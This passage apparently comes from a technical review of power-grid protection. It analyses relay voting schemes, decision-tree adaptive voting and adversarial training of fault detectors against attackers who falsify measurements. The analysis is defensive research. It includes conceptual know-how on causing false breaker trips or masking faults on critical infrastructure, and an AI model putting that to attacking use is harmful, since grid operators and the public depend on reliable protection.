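| Relays needed for a trip | Attacker controls one relay's output: false trip | Attacker controls one: missed fault | Attacker controls two: false trip | Attacker controls two: missed fault |
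|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | Certain | 0.01% | Certain | 1% |
| Two of three | 2% | 2% | Certain | Certain |
| All three | 0.01% | Certain | 1% | Certain |

The two-of-three vote is the only voting scheme in which a single compromised relay can neither force a false trip nor mask a fault by itself. But the compromised relay still raises the scheme's error rates from 0.03 percent to about 2 percent, higher than those of one honest relay.

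Using three different learned models on the same data gives only partial protection, because an alteration designed to fool one often fools another, as it did in Niazazari and Livani's tests. Even with three models, a utility would want each relay to have its own instruments.

### Letting a classifier choose the voting rule

Since the right threshold depends on the grid, a utility could let a classifier decide when the relays should vote on whether to trip a breaker. Bernabeu proposed this in his doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech. His scheme places three redundant relays where a false trip would do the most harm. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons, uses synchrophasor data to label the whole grid "safe" or "stressed". Any one relay can trip the breaker when the grid is safe, but the relays must vote when it is stressed. Bernabeu leaves fault detection to the relays because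 he holds that wide-area measurements should not intervene directly in high-speed protection.

To train the tree, Bernabeu varied the load in a detailed model of California's grid. For each pattern of load, he simulated a fault together with one or two needless trips caused by hidden failures. He labelled the grid "stressed" if the power-flow calculation then had no solution, a common sign of instability. Separate trees for winter and summer each misclassified about 1 percent of cases.

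Further tests, with generators, loads or lines out of service, were harder. The winter tree made 14 errors in 660 cases, and the summer tree made 49 in 1,137. Of the summer tree's errors, 41 were stressed cases labelled "safe", about 8 percent of all stressed cases. This mistake would leave one relay in sole control when a false trip would be most harmful.

Bernabeu argues that "no harm is done" when the tree is wrong. If it wrongly selects a single relay, the line has the protection that is common today. If it selects voting unnecessarily, the line has the protection that some utilities use all the time. The argument is reasonable for chance errors, but it compares each mistake with a different existing practice. A utility that already uses voting all the time would lose that protection whenever the tree wrongly selected a single relay.

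The defence is weaker against an attacker, who can choose when the tree is wrong. Suppose the vote requires two of three relays and each again has an error rate of 1 percent. Making a stressed grid appear safe to the tree would raise the chance of a false trip from 0.03 percent to 1 percent. If the attacker also controlled the relay left in charge, a false trip would be certain, whereas under the vote the attacker would need to control two relays.

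Making a safe grid appear stressed forces the relays to vote, which could mask a fault, but only in some designs. If the relays are independent and equally good, the vote misses fewer faults than a single relay, so forcing a vote would help the grid. The single relay is more dependable only if it is much more sensitive than the other two, for example to a fallen conductor that draws little current. The other two could then outvote it when it detects a fault. A designer who wanted high dependability in a safe grid could instead let any one of the three relays trip. Forcing a vote would then raise the miss rate about 300-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.03 percent.

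Neither attack causes harm on its own. The tree cannot open a breaker, so a false "safe" label has no effect until a relay errs or an attacker fools one. A false "stressed" label matters only if most of the relays miss a fault. But a grid can stay stressed for hours, and a wrong label that lasts that long gives a hidden failure much more time to cause harm than a brief error in a trip decision would.

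Voting adds too little delay to be a serious obstacle. Quint, Badayos and Mazur (2012), in *Implementation of a Security-Dependability Adaptive Voting Scheme*, connected the decision tree to a controller that counted the relays' votes. The controller took about 2 milliseconds on average and never more than 3.2. *Practical Implementation of a Security-Dependability Adaptive Voting Scheme Using Decision Trees* also found the scheme practical with only a few PMUs. Using few measurements makes the scheme cheaper but gives each reading more influence on the label. In Bernabeu's simulations, the current on one line was enough to classify about 95 percent of cases correctly.

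Later work has kept the basic idea. *A New Adaptive Dependability-Security Approach to Enhance Wide Area Back-Up Protection* uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to classify the grid as stressed or unstressed. It uses logic gates to combine an existing distance relay's decision with one based on wide-area data. Its tests cover simulated grids in New England and northern India. If the stress classification also relies on wide-area data, a single false data stream could affect both it and the wide-area trip decision.

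### Whether adversarial training trades one error for the other

The effect of adversarial training on the two errors is easiest to follow through the model's score s, which is higher when a window looks more like a fault. The model trips when s exceeds a threshold t. Suppose an attacker's permitted changes can move any score by at most S. The model resists attacks in both directions only if:

highest healthy score + S < t < lowest fault score − S

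A threshold can prevent both false trips and masked faults only if the gap between healthy and faulty scores is wider than 2S, where S is the furthest an attacker can move a score. If healthy windows score up to −4 and faults score at least 4, a threshold of 0 withstands an attacker who can move scores by 3. If the attacker can move them by 5, a threshold of 2 still prevents false trips but lets the attacker hide some faults, while a threshold of −2 still catches every fault but lets the attacker cause some false trips.

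Moving the threshold therefore only makes one error harder to cause and the other easier. A model that responds less to small changes has a smaller S, which makes both false trips and masked faults harder to cause. Adversarial training can achieve this by making the model rely on inputs that are harder to manipulate. But it can also shift the threshold, and a single accuracy score may not show which has happened.

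A detector with only one reading shows the threshold effect by itself. Suppose the reading averages −2 on a healthy line and +2 during a fault, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. An attacker can shift it by 0.5. There are 1,000 healthy windows for each faulty one, but a missed fault costs 50 times as much as a false trip, so the healthy windows carry 20 times the weight. The cheapest threshold, without and with the attacker in mind, is:

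ordinary: t = ln(20) / (2 × 2) = 0.75

robust: t = ln(20) / (2 × 1.5) = 1.00

The robust version uses 1.5 because the attacker can bring each average half a unit closer to the other.

| Threshold | False trips, no attack | Missed faults, no attack | False trips, attacked | Missed faults, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.75 | 0.30% | 10.5% | 1.23% | 22.6% |
| Robust, 1.00 | 0.14% | 15.8% | 0.62% | 30.8% |

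The robust threshold halves the false trips under attack and lowers the total expected loss from an attack by about 8 percent. But it makes missed faults more common, with or without an attacker, so someone who worried mainly about masked faults would think this defence makes things worse. If missed faults were harmful enough to outweigh the healthy windows, the threshold would move in the opposite direction and the defence would add false trips.

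*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves for similar bell-shaped data that the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy grows when one class is rarer than the other. This is unfavourable for grid protection, because faults are extremely rare. *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification* (2019) proves, under its own assumptions, that more robustness reduces accuracy somewhat. The loss may be small, however. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) finds that even in the worst case it grows only with the square of the attacker's limit, so halving the limit cuts the loss to about a quarter. That result is for the best possible classifier, and the paper notes that practical training methods rarely do so well.

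These proofs concern simple statistical classes, and real waveforms give a model many more ways to become less sensitive. Experiments on grid data are more encouraging but do not settle the question. In testing retrained models, Saber and colleagues attacked only towards the label "fault", and Efatinasab and colleagues had no healthy class in their data, so neither team could have detected a trade-off between the two errors.

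Some robust designs deliberately guard against only one kind of error. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) considers attackers who want only false negatives, such as spam that a filter lets through. The paper's network can guarantee that no change below a calculated size will move an input out of one chosen class. If an engineer chose "fault" as that class, the guarantee would cover masked faults but not false trips. This could suit a supervising model that can only block trips, provided the relay behind it is hard to fool. It would be much less suitable for a model that trips the breaker on its own, because an attacker could aim for false trips instead.

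A test of adversarial training would start with two copies of the same detector, one trained normally and one adversarially. The team would set both thresholds to give the same false-trip rate on ordinary data, so that a shift in the threshold could not be mistaken for an improvement in the model. They would then alter healthy windows to look faulty and real faults to look healthy, including by some methods not used in training. If both attacks succeeded less often and ordinary misses did not rise, the training would have reduced the risk of both false trips and masked faults. If attacks on healthy windows succeeded less often but attacks on real faults succeeded more often, it would have traded one risk for the other.

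The healthy data would need to include many examples of switching, transformer energisation and other disturbances that resemble faults, since an attacker could most easily push these over the threshold. If a detector makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless disturbances cause a false trip would therefore take about 3,000 separate disturbances without an error. Thousands of overlapping windows from a few recordings would not be enough, because they are not independent.
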